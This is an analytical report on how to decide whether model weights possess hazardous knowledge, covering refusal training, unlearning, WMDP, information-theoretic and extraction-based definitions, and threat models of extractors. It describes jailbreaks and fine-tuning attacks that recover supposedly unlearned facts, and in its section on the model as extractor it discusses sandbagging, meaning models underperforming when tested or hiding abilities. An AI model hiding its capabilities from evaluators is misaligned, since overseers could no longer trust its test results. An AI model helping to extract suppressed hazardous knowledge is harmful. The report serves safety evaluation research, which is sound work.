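# When hazardous knowledge in model weights counts as possessed: capability evaluations, uplift and unlearning

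## Hazardous content in model weights and the decisions that depend on it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets the model's weights, usually billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Some training text covers virology, toxic chemicals or software flaws, so a model can acquire hazardous knowledge, meaning facts or procedures that would help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological agents or cyber-attacks.

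Whether a model has hazardous knowledge is often not a yes-or-no question. A model may decline to state a fact, fail to produce it, or produce it only for a user who types a password, while someone with the right tools can still extract it from the weights. In this report, a model possesses some content in its weights if that content counts as knowledge the model has. Developers, outside evaluators and researchers who try to remove knowledge from models all need to decide whether a model possesses hazardous content, but for different reasons.

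### How facts get into the weights

Training begins with weights that are close to random. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports training a model of 501 billion weights on 23.8 trillion tokens.

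A model whose weights encode that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 will predict text about the organization slightly better than a model whose weights don't. Training therefore pushes the weights toward encoding that fact, although no step in the process stores it as a record. Training produces skills in the same way, because a model that has seen enough computer code predicts code better if it can follow what the code does.

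A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on inferring a model's size from the facts it can recall, cites estimates of about 2 and about 3.6 bits of knowledge per weight. At those rates, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 to 25 billion bits, or roughly 2 to 3 gigabytes. That is a tiny fraction of the training text, so a model keeps some facts and loses others, and its developer has no list of which facts it kept.

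Nobody can draw up the list afterwards by reading the weights, either. Interpretability researchers have a rough account of how models recall facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case in which attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers combine what has arrived and add the associated fact. For the name "Michael Jordan", attention heads bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and an MLP layer can then add basketball. But these associations are hard to read from the weights because a model represents far more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features.

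*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reviews evidence that different subsets of the weights can encode the same fact, and that recall depends on how the question is worded. Models answer paraphrases of the same question inconsistently, and a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer that B is A. A wrong answer to one wording is therefore poor evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

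Some researchers have traced individual facts to particular neurons and edited them, but they started with facts they already knew, and such edits often fail to carry over to related questions. A method that starts from a known fact doesn't suit an auditor who is trying to find out whether the weights contain anything hazardous. Auditors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, which they get by questioning the model, examining its internal activity, or training it further and testing what it can then do.

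### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

Developers usually use refusal training to stop a model from giving out hazardous facts. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In refusal training, the examples pair harmful requests with replies that decline them. It works most of the time. In its own tests, Reflection AI found that Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests. Users also write prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get around refusals.

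Refusal training seems to leave a model's factual knowledge where it was. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) report earlier work that compared models before and after this later stage of training. Factual knowledge stayed largely in the same places, while the internal patterns associated with refusal changed considerably. A refusal is therefore very little evidence about whether a model possesses hazardous knowledge.

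Unlearning is more ambitious. It aims to change a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. This definition covers two different outcomes, which causes most of the trouble. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that researchers have used the word both for removing information from the weights and for making it harder to reach. The two can look identical from the outside. A model that has gone through unlearning typically answers wrongly or produces gibberish where a model with refusal training would decline, but gibberish does not establish that the knowledge is gone.

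In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a subject before training, so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology relevant to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a keyword list, 8.42% of the main training text, and they then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what was left. They estimate that even the version with a second, more careful screening step used less than 1% of the computation that training took. Applying filtering to a model that already exists would mean rerunning its training, which Deeb and Roger call impractical. This is much of the reason developers turn to unlearning.

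The term "data filtering" doesn't specify what a developer removed. Reflection AI lists it among Beam's safety measures, but the filters it describes removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and it leaves filters for individual harms to future training runs. Listing data filtering as a safety measure therefore doesn't establish that Beam's training data excluded hazardous biology.

### Open and closed weights

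The value of these measures depends on who can access the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users exchange text with the model through a chat page or an API (an interface for other programs), and the developer can monitor the traffic, block some of it, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Beam, publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can privately alter it however they like.

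O'Brien and colleagues regard this freedom to modify as the defining problem for the safety of open models. They report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (small adjustments of the weights), or fewer, consistently undo earlier techniques meant to resist tampering. Their own models, trained on filtered data, withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. This is strong evidence that facts a model never learned are harder to bring out than facts that training has suppressed, at least for models of that size.

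Customers can fine-tune some closed models through an API without receiving the weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) counts malicious use of that service among the attacks that unlearning should guard against. Open models also trail closed ones in ability by only six to twelve months, according to O'Brien and colleagues (2025), so a finding about what a closed model contains today is a fair guess at what a downloadable model will contain within a year or so.

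### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers need test questions to measure hazardous knowledge in models, but a public list of truly hazardous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues therefore built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the hazardous material, closely related to it, or a component of it. Li and colleagues removed whatever the reviewers flagged as sensitive.

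Guessing earns 25%. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested in 2024, scored 82.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in cyber-security.

WMDP is convenient for judging whether a model possesses hazardous knowledge because its questions are innocuous and models rarely refuse them. Refusal training therefore has little effect on the results, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) relies on this to measure a model's capability separately from its tendency to refuse.

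The use of harmless questions as a proxy still needs justification, since a model's performance on them might not predict its performance on harmful ones. Li and colleagues checked this with a private test of 122 biology questions they had removed for containing sensitive information. A model with 7 billion weights scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the proxy in biology, but the check didn't cover the other two subjects.

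What follows from a score is a separate matter. Li and colleagues suggest an asymmetry: a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together into the steps that a weapon requires. The caution about high scores has held up, and for more reasons than they gave:

- O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. When they dropped every question that three other models could get right from the options alone, 868 of the 1,273 remained.
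- Contamination can inflate a score, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns, because some test items resemble text that the model saw in training.
- Real attackers face open-ended problems with no options to pick from, a mismatch that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists among the limits of its own evaluation.

The other half of the asymmetry, the inference from a low score to missing knowledge, is less reliable. Some low scores result from formatting errors. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which uses WMDP alongside harder tests, describes two models that sometimes gave their answers in the wrong format, so the testers added a step to extract the intended choice. A more serious problem is that the inference assumes nobody has trained the model to score low. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method cut the 7-billion-weight model's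 biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger later tested that method and others by retraining models on some of the supposedly removed facts and then asking about others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models regained at least 88% of their earlier accuracy on facts learned in ordinary training. If a model has been through unlearning, then, a low WMDP score needs further testing before anyone concludes that the knowledge is gone.

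### Three decisions and one invented case

The ruling on possession feeds into three decisions, and each one needs something different from it.

Developers have to decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold, the level of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues collect examples from 2025. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Underrating a model is the more dangerous error in these decisions, so evaluators want to know the most that someone could get out of it and care little about how it answers ordinary requests.

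A policymaker or developer may instead ask about uplift, which is how much having the model increases a would-be attacker's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their other resources. Estimates of uplift depend heavily on what the model is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a model that looks up hazardous information with a search tool probably offers limited uplift, since the attacker could use the search tool directly. Reflection AI compares Beam with other open models and rates its risk "Limited" because it doesn't materially worsen the threat beyond what they already pose. By that standard, a model could hold a lot of hazardous knowledge and still receive that rating if other open models hold as much. Uplift is also expensive to measure because it requires trials with people, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* states that it uses benchmark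 scores as a substitute.

A claim that unlearning has removed some knowledge is about the weights themselves. Its truth doesn't depend on who has access to them or what else is on the internet.

Here is an invented case in which the three differ. A developer runs an unlearning method on a closed-weight model, offers no fine-tuning to its customers, and announces that a certain hazardous fact is gone. The model refuses when asked for the fact. An evaluator with special access then fine-tunes it for an hour on a few hundred questions about other facts, none of which reveals this one, and the model states the fact correctly. The same fact is in a textbook that any university library holds, and the model's answer adds nothing to the textbook's account.

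The claim that the model unlearned this fact is false. The evaluator's examples couldn't have taught the model the fact, so it was in the weights throughout. But the fact provides no uplift, and wouldn't even if the model recited it to everyone who asked, because an attacker could find it in a library.

The threshold decision is harder. The evaluator has shown that anyone who can fine-tune the model could recover the fact with an hour's work, but at present no customer can fine-tune it. A cautious developer would record the fact as something the model can supply, while one that assesses only what its customers can reach would leave it out. Neither would conclude that a single textbook fact puts the model over the threshold, which concerns significant help. But suppose the evaluator gets the same result across a whole subject, including material that no library has, and the developer plans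 to publish the weights next month. The developer could then no longer justify leaving the material out, and would also need to redo the uplift assessment.

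## Choosing a definition of possession

In the invented case of the library fact, the developer and the evaluator could keep arguing about whether the model possessed the fact before the hour of fine-tuning, because they may mean different things by "possessed". Four definitions are worth considering, ranging from a strict one, on which any trace of the answer in the weights counts as possession, to a loose one, on which only the model's everyday answers count. The looser the definition, the easier it is for a developer to claim that knowledge has gone.

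### Any trace in the weights

The strictest definition uses Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. If Y is an unknown answer, its entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about it, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen X. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

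Deeb and Roger use this to define what unlearning should achieve. Let θ be the weights after the original training, U the unlearning process, and Y the answer to some question. The process has fully removed the information about that question if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct year, or 1949. Suppose the developer also trained and unlearned a model in a world where the year was 1949 and the training text gave that date. The two sets of weights would differ somewhat because training involves chance, but if the unlearning worked, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world they came from. If someone could always tell, and the two years were equally likely beforehand, the weights would carry one bit of information about the answer.

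Deeb and Roger restrict the criterion to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Asked how old an organization is, for example, anyone with a basic sense of history can rule out a million years. A model could lose all information about that question only by losing its sense of history too, which no developer wants.

The mutual-information criterion works well for detecting knowledge that remains in a model trained to answer wrongly. One of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on incorrect answers. Suppose it works perfectly on the two-year question, so that the model now always answers 1949. The model would score zero on a quiz. But if the correct answer had been 1949, the same method would have produced a model that answers 1948, so anyone who knows what the developer did can still infer the correct answer from the weights. The method has therefore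 removed no information by this criterion.

Deeb and Roger prefer this standard because information that is only harder to reach can become easy to reach again, through a jailbreak or some fine-tuning. The standard seems right for what "removed" ought to mean, but it is too strict as a general definition of possession because it ignores how much information remains and how hard it is to extract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone with unlimited computing power could study the unlearned weights and name the right year 51% of the time. That is about 0.0003 bits of information. No attacker would gain anything from it, but the unlearning would still fail the test. Strongly encrypted information would also fail, because encryption leaves all of the Shannon information in place.

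The criterion is also hard to apply in practice, because it concerns how the weights would vary if the answer varied, and an auditor sees only one answer and one set of weights. Deeb and Roger therefore estimate the mutual information indirectly, from how many facts an attacker can recover. The mutual information must be high if the attacker recovers many facts, but it is only probably low if the attacker does no better than chance.

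### What a limited reader can use

Shannon's measure assumes a reader who can carry out any computation, however long. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a limited one. They start from a predictive family V, which is the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. Each rule f takes the evidence X, or no evidence at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible answer. The predictive V-entropy is the reader's remaining uncertainty under the best permitted rule:

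H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that the rules in V can approach, and E is an average over cases. The formula charges a rule according to how little probability it gave to the true answer. A probability of one half costs one bit, one eighth costs three, and certainty costs nothing. The V-information from X to Y is the saving that the evidence makes possible:

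I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues add the condition that the reader may always ignore the evidence. This guarantees that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

The paper that defines V-information doesn't discuss hazardous facts in model weights, but its definition applies if X is the weights together with a question. Suppose a model refuses every question about a set of historical events, each with two equally likely years, and two readers start with the same weights. The first reader may only ask each question once. Because the refusals are all alike, this reader still has one bit of uncertainty per event, the same as without the model, so the V-information is zero. The second reader may first fine-tune the model on unrelated events, and then gets nine years in ten right, giving each answer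 a probability of 90%. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per event, so the V-information is 0.53 bits per event.

The example also shows why fine-tuning can be evidence of what the model contained beforehand. Under the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, no computation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y. Computation can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage of their definition because computation often makes data more useful. So if the fine-tuning examples contain no information about the remaining events, fine-tuning can make the years of those events easier to read but can't supply them.

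V-information is an average over many questions, while a regulator may care about a single fact. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, supply a version for single cases, which they call pointwise V-information:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

The rule g is the best one without the evidence, and g′ is the best one with it. In the invented example, each event the second reader gets right scores 0.85 bits, and each one the reader gets wrong scores −2.32 bits, because tossing a coin would have been better. The score for a fact also depends on the set of questions it belongs to, since g and g′ are the best rules for the whole set. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues would expect the review "That was great!" to score differently among restaurant reviews than among film reviews.

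Their experiments suggest one advantage of counting bits over counting right answers. They trained four language models for ten rounds on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth round, V-information on the test questions had fallen to its lowest point for all four models, while accuracy had dropped only slightly. The models were assigning less probability to the right answers well before they began to give wrong ones. A weak unlearning method might have the same effect, and an accuracy score could fail to show it.

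One objection is that the result depends on the reader. Xu and colleagues say that V-information is explicit about its assumptions "as a feature instead of a bug", and I think they're right for questions about attackers, because attackers have limits. Dependence on the reader is awkward for an unlearning claim, because if someone published a better fine-tuning method tomorrow, a model could come to possess a fact without any change in its weights. The result also depends on what the reader already knows. A historian who sees the question will give the right year whatever the weights contain, so we have to compare how well the same reader answers the question with the model and without it.

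### What an efficient procedure can extract

Cryptographers needed a definition of knowledge for machines long before language models existed. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) studies exchanges of messages in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true. It calls an exchange zero-knowledge if the verifier, given only that the statement is true, could have quickly computed everything it saw without the prover's help. On this view, receiving knowledge means receiving something you couldn't easily have worked out yourself.

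A related problem is how a prover can show that it knows a secret. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) builds on the idea that a machine knows a string if an efficient procedure with access to the machine can output that string, even if the machine itself never does. This procedure is called a knowledge extractor.

In one example, two networks, G1 and G2, are the same apart from the labels on their points. The prover claims to know how to relabel one as the other. It sends the verifier a copy of G1 with its labels freshly scrambled. The verifier picks G1 or G2 at random, and the prover must show how the copy matches the chosen network. A prover who doesn't know the relabeling can prepare for only one choice, so it succeeds half the time. If a prover can handle both choices for the same copy, an extractor can obtain both answers and combine them into the relabeling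 from G1 to G2.

In the formal definition, x is the public problem, p(x) is the probability that the prover convinces the verifier, and κ(x) is the knowledge error, roughly the chance of convincing the verifier without the knowledge. Whenever p(x) is greater than κ(x), the extractor must output a correct answer within an expected number of steps of at most

|x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x))

where |x| is the length of the problem and c is a constant. In the network example κ is one half. A prover that succeeds 75% of the time gives a bound of 4 × |x|^c steps, and one that succeeds 51% of the time gives 100 × |x|^c.

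Three features of this definition carry over well to language models:

- Weak performance lengthens the search and doesn't settle the matter. Earlier definitions required nothing of the extractor when a prover succeeded only very rarely, and Bellare and Goldreich argue that this was a serious flaw. A model that states a hazardous fact once in a thousand attempts is a similar case.
- A single extractor has to work for every prover. This stops anyone from writing a new extractor for each prover with that prover's secret already inside it. An evaluator should likewise fix the extraction procedure without using the answers it is meant to find.
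- The definition is only informative when the answer is hard to find without the machine. If anyone can compute it from the problem alone, an extractor can ignore the prover altogether.

The limits on access carry over less well to language models. Bellare and Goldreich do not give the extractor the prover's private inputs or random choices, because they want to define the knowledge that the exchange demonstrates to an outsider. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read and change any of its weights, so a definition of extractability for language models has to specify which operations are allowed.

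Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) draw one such line in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*. A model's explicit knowledge is what someone can quickly and reliably get by sampling answers to well-chosen prompts. Its implicit knowledge is what any algorithm can get, within a fixed computing budget, from the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text. Implicit knowledge includes explicit knowledge, because sampling is itself an algorithm that uses those probabilities. Hongler and colleagues want to use the implicit knowledge that isn't explicit to train better models. They aren't writing about safety, but the distinction fits the problem of refusal well. They mention that after alignment training, a model may refuse a question that its earlier version could have answered.

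They give a simple argument that the remainder is large. To see a particular sentence appear even once by sampling takes about 1/P attempts, where P is the sentence's probability. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with an (invented) probability of one half, would take about a million attempts. Someone with direct access to the probabilities can calculate P at once. Such a person can also test a statement s without asking the model to answer anything, by comparing its probability in two contexts c, one that introduces it as true and one that introduces it as false:

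Δ(s) = log P(s | c, "true") − log P(s | c, "false")

A positive difference counts as a vote for "true". An auditor could apply this test to the statement that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and then to the same statement with the year changed to 1949.

Implicit knowledge is too broad a definition of possession in one respect and too narrow in another. Hongler and colleagues point out that a model can rate a correct solution above incorrect ones without being able to write it. This would help an attacker who already has a short list of candidates, but might not help one who has none. The narrowness is more serious for unlearning. An algorithm that can only read output probabilities can't change the weights, so it couldn't do the fine-tuning that Deeb and Roger used to recover supposedly unlearned facts. Another algorithm might have found those facts in the probabilities,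 but there is no guarantee that one would.

Under every version of extractability, one successful procedure shows that a model possesses the knowledge, but no number of failed procedures can rule that out, because a better one may exist.

### What the model says in ordinary use

The loosest definition counts only what a model states or uses in ordinary operation. It is possible to write it as a formula. Let D be the range of prompts that everyday users would send on some question, and let the model possess the answer if

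E over c in D of [ P(correct answer | c) ] > t

for some threshold t, such as 50%.

Many researchers have in effect used this definition. Deeb and Roger argue that most evaluations of unlearning look only at outputs, and so measure a model's propensity to use the knowledge. They still see direct prompting as a way to measure how often a model reveals unlearned information when nobody is attacking it, which the developer of a homework assistant might reasonably want to know.

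For most other purposes the definition fails on easy cases. Under it, a model that refuses every question about virology would possess no knowledge of virology. The result also depends on things other than the weights. Hongler and colleagues note that even explicit knowledge varies with the decoding policy, the settings by which a program picks each next token from the model's probabilities. It would be strange if a developer could rid a model of hazardous knowledge by changing a sampling setting. Hongler and colleagues add that the idea of explicit knowledge barely applies to a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, since it only continues text and may not answer at all.

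### Containing an answer and knowing it

All four definitions leave out computing time, which is part of what people usually mean by "know". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that knowing an answer is largely a matter of knowing how to compute it in a reasonable time. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can work out that 43 × 37 = 1591, but most of the same people are stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it isn't clear whether these people know the factors.

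Aaronson proposes asking which families of questions someone can answer efficiently, rather than whether they can answer a single question. This mostly resolves the puzzle about 1591, because people have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring. He makes a similar point about the largest prime known in 2011, 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also specifies exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would call that number known. Aaronson suggests the difference is that there is a fast way to write out the digits of the first number and no proven fast way to find the second.

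This is a good argument against treating Shannon information as knowledge. A phrase can determine an answer that the person saying it doesn't know, and weights can likewise determine an answer that the model can't produce. The argument is also a reason to define possession relative to a stated family of questions. Models often can't reverse a fact they have learned, so a model might name the year an organization began but fail to name the organization when given the year.

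Aaronson admits the proposal has a gap, because one question can belong to many families. Whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) is hard if treated as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial once you notice that it ends in 0. He doesn't think complexity theory has produced a satisfying formal account of knowledge, and he is unsure one is possible.

Philosophers also distinguish between occurrent and dispositional belief. A person's occurrent beliefs are the ones they are thinking about now, while their dispositional beliefs are the ones they would bring to mind if prompted, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France. A file of weights on a disk isn't computing anything, so if possession had to be occurrent, no stored model would possess any knowledge. Claims about possession are therefore claims about dispositions, meaning what a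 model would output under some conditions. People disagree about which conditions to include, such as being asked an ordinary question, given a password or fine-tuned for an hour.

Being disposed to give an answer is different from having stored it, which complicates a definition of possession based on dispositions. Aaronson observes that many people have already come across the fact that 91 is composite but need a moment to recall it, while almost nobody has come across the fact that 83,190 is composite, yet everyone agrees to it at once. A model could similarly produce a hazardous procedure it never read by reasoning from things it did read. It can't work out unguessable facts such as dates this way, so it can give them reliably only if something put them into it, which makes them convenient for tests of unlearning.

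### Whether a locked book knows anything

One might accept all of this and still say that a model with suppressed knowledge contains hazardous facts but knows nothing, like a locked book.

A book has no method for answering questions, so the reader has to find the page, understand it and apply it to the case at hand. Aaronson discusses an extreme case, a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length along with the next reply. It would converse perfectly but would be too big to fit in the observable universe. Some philosophers hold that such a table would understand nothing, while a compact program that gave the same replies would need concepts and an ability to reason, and so would have a much better claim to understanding. Aaronson finds this argument interesting but declines to endorse it.

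A language model is much closer to the compact program. It has room for only a few bits of knowledge per weight, and it can take a question in the user's own words and fit the answer to their situation. Suppressing its knowledge of a subject need not damage those abilities. For a bare date, though, the comparison with a book is fairly good, since the model also has to store the date in some form. The comparison gets worse as the knowledge becomes more practical, because a model that has a procedure may also be able to adapt it or work out why it failed.

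Model weights can be a concern even if they know nothing, because of what someone could learn from them. A laboratory keeps a dangerous manual in a safe for the same reason. The locked-book view is therefore wrong to infer that a book is no concern because it knows nothing. The three decisions about thresholds, uplift and unlearning can be made without settling whether a model can know anything.

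They do require a way to tell whether the hazardous content came from the weights or from the person extracting it. Aaronson's discussion of waterfalls helps with this. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as playing chess under a suitable labeling of its states. Aaronson replies that anyone who tried to get chess moves out of a waterfall would have to do all the work of choosing the moves when constructing the labeling. He conjectures that any program that plays chess with the help of a waterfall could be replaced by an equally good program that doesn't use one. The locked book differs from the waterfall because a locksmith who has never read it can't recite its contents without it.

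Adding that comparison to the cryptographers' definition gives the most workable account of possession, one based on extraction that doesn't require a knower. Possession is relative to a set of permitted operations and a budget. A model possesses the answers to a family of questions if a procedure that doesn't already contain those answers can use the permitted operations to get them from the model within the budget, and does clearly better than the same procedure applied to a similar model that never learned them.

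I would keep the other definitions for narrower uses. Mutual information is the right definition when a developer claims that a fact is gone from the weights, and one successful extraction under these rules refutes that claim. Usable information suits uplift, which depends on a particular kind of attacker with particular limits. Ordinary behavior is enough for a developer worried only about accidental disclosure. A danger threshold needs the extraction definition, and the result will depend heavily on which operations and what budget the evaluator allows.

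## Choosing whose access and how much effort count

Whether a model possesses hazardous knowledge depends on which operations are permitted and how much effort is allowed, so two evaluations can reach different results and both be correct. For example, an engineer with a copy of the weights might take an afternoon to extract a fact that a member of the public may never get by typing questions. An evaluator therefore has to specify an extractor, meaning whoever is trying to get the content out, and a limit on the extractor's effort. The extractor may be an ordinary user, a customer who can fine-tune the model, or someone who holds the weights. It may also be the model itself, which might use knowledge that evaluators never got it to show.

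### Which tests suit which extractor

Deeb and Roger sort tests of unlearning by the threat each one addresses. For regular use, they list direct prompting. Some attackers know none of the removed information and rely on jailbreaks, or on steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it runs. To test for this, researchers can try a sample of these attacks or run Deeb and Roger's own retraining test. Attackers may also retrain the model cheaply on the removed material itself. To test for this, researchers measure how many training steps or examples the model needs to become useful again.

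Evaluators often know what access people will have but not which attack they will choose. The table below rearranges the tests by access and adds the model itself. Held-out facts are facts that the evaluator kept out of the fine-tuning data and that nobody could guess from the facts in it.

| Extractor | What the extractor can do | Tests that apply | What a failure to extract supports |
|---|---|---|---|
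| Ordinary user | Ask, ask again, copy published jailbreaks | Direct prompting, repeated sampling, a range of jailbreaks | The content is hard to get through the normal interface |
| Customer with fine-tuning access | Also train the model on chosen examples, within the provider's rules | Fine-tuning through the same service, scored on held-out facts | Customers can't easily unlock the content at present |
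| Holder of the weights | Read and change any weight, unobserved | Fine-tuning with many different settings, steering, probes of internal activity | The content is gone or expensive to recover |
| The model itself | Use whatever it has while it works | Training on good demonstrations, reinforcement learning | The model probably isn't underperforming on tasks of that kind |

Testing a model only with direct prompts underestimates what ordinary users can get from it, because they can copy a jailbreak from the internet without understanding it. Evaluators also can't try every jailbreak. Deeb and Roger note that the unlearning method of Li and colleagues held up well against many automated attacks, but hand-written ones got past it.

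Ordinary users can do even more with an open-weight model. The safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the model developer's own team. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download. An evaluator therefore can't clear an open-weight model by showing that ordinary users get nothing from the version its developer released.

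When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the provider can screen the training examples, limit their number and close the account. A fair test uses the same service under the same restrictions, because an evaluator with free access to the weights would overstate what customers can do. The restrictions may not achieve much, though. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning through an API can override the safety guardrails of hosted models.

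Holders of the weights can include thieves. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes the RAND Corporation's five levels of thief, which range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. The second level is one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Google DeepMind argues in its safety framework that the people who would gain most from help with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as RAND's third level, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. That argument is reasonable for people who steal weights for their own use, but it doesn't cover a capable thief who publishes them.

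The model itself needs no outside access to use what it knows. It may do badly on a hazardous task in testing and well in use, perhaps because it tends to underperform when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In a post about experiments with models trained to hide an ability, Roger and Greenblatt examine two remedies: training on good demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. A few good demonstrations usually brought the ability out. But people may be unable to write good demonstrations of a task they do poorly, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model produces at least occasionally.

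Roger and Greenblatt regard their results as moderate evidence that sandbagging is hard to sustain. They caution that capabilities could be harder to elicit from a model that can influence what it learns from training than from their test models. Developers haven't ruled the problem out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities, and recognize evaluations more often, than the company believes.

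### How much effort to allow

The main argument for a generous limit is that an evaluator may have weeks before a release, while the people who download the model have years. Roger and Greenblatt hold that a developer considering an open release has to estimate what the model could do with the best supporting software anyone will build over the next several years, because nobody can take the weights back. They don't ask this of a developer assessing the risks of a model on its own servers, since that developer chooses the software. Also, if one group spends a million dollars unlocking a model and then publishes the result, everyone else only has to download it.

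A person with enough data can teach almost any model almost anything. If unlimited training counted, even a model with random weights would possess all of virology, because somebody could train it on virology textbooks. A standard that no model can pass is useless for deciding which models to release, and withholding a model gives up the benefits of openness. Tse and colleagues list several, including independent audits, research that requires direct access to the weights, and the use of models on data that must stay on its owner's premises. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require information to be hard enough to reach, but add that researchers have overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

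These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because effort includes new information, computing time and engineering skill, which can be limited separately. Adding new information about the hazardous subject turns elicitation into teaching, so the extractor should add none of the answers and nothing that implies them. Computing time and engineering skill add no facts about virology, so an evaluator can allow plenty of both. This division works well for unguessable facts but less well for skills, because practice in a subject may create an ability as well as reveal one, and the fine-tuning test must be designed carefully to separate the two.

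However generous the limit is, the evaluator should put it in numbers before testing begins. Zhang proposes describing the imagined attacker by technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and time. Evaluators would fix this description in advance, as medical researchers fix a plan of analysis before a trial. Even the number of attempts can decide the result. If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is

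pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a hypothetical p of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 10% in five attempts and 87% in a hundred. Zhang asks which figure better reflects an attacker's time and money, and finds many developers' policies too vague to tell.

The verdict also needs a date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever the model's training, tools or method of release changes materially.

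### The cost of getting the content elsewhere

One could also limit effort by counting extraction only when it costs no more than getting the same content from the best alternative source. An attacker who can buy a textbook for $80 won't spend $5,000 fine-tuning a model to recover its contents (both prices are invented). Tse and colleagues use a similar comparison when assessing releases, and hold that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible.

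The comparison suits that purpose but makes a poor definition of possession, because a model could gain or lose knowledge without any change to its weights. If the last copy of the textbook disappeared, the model would come to possess the fact that day. Likewise, a developer could claim that its model no longer possessed some knowledge because a competitor had released a model from which that knowledge was easier to extract, even though the developer's model had unlearned nothing.

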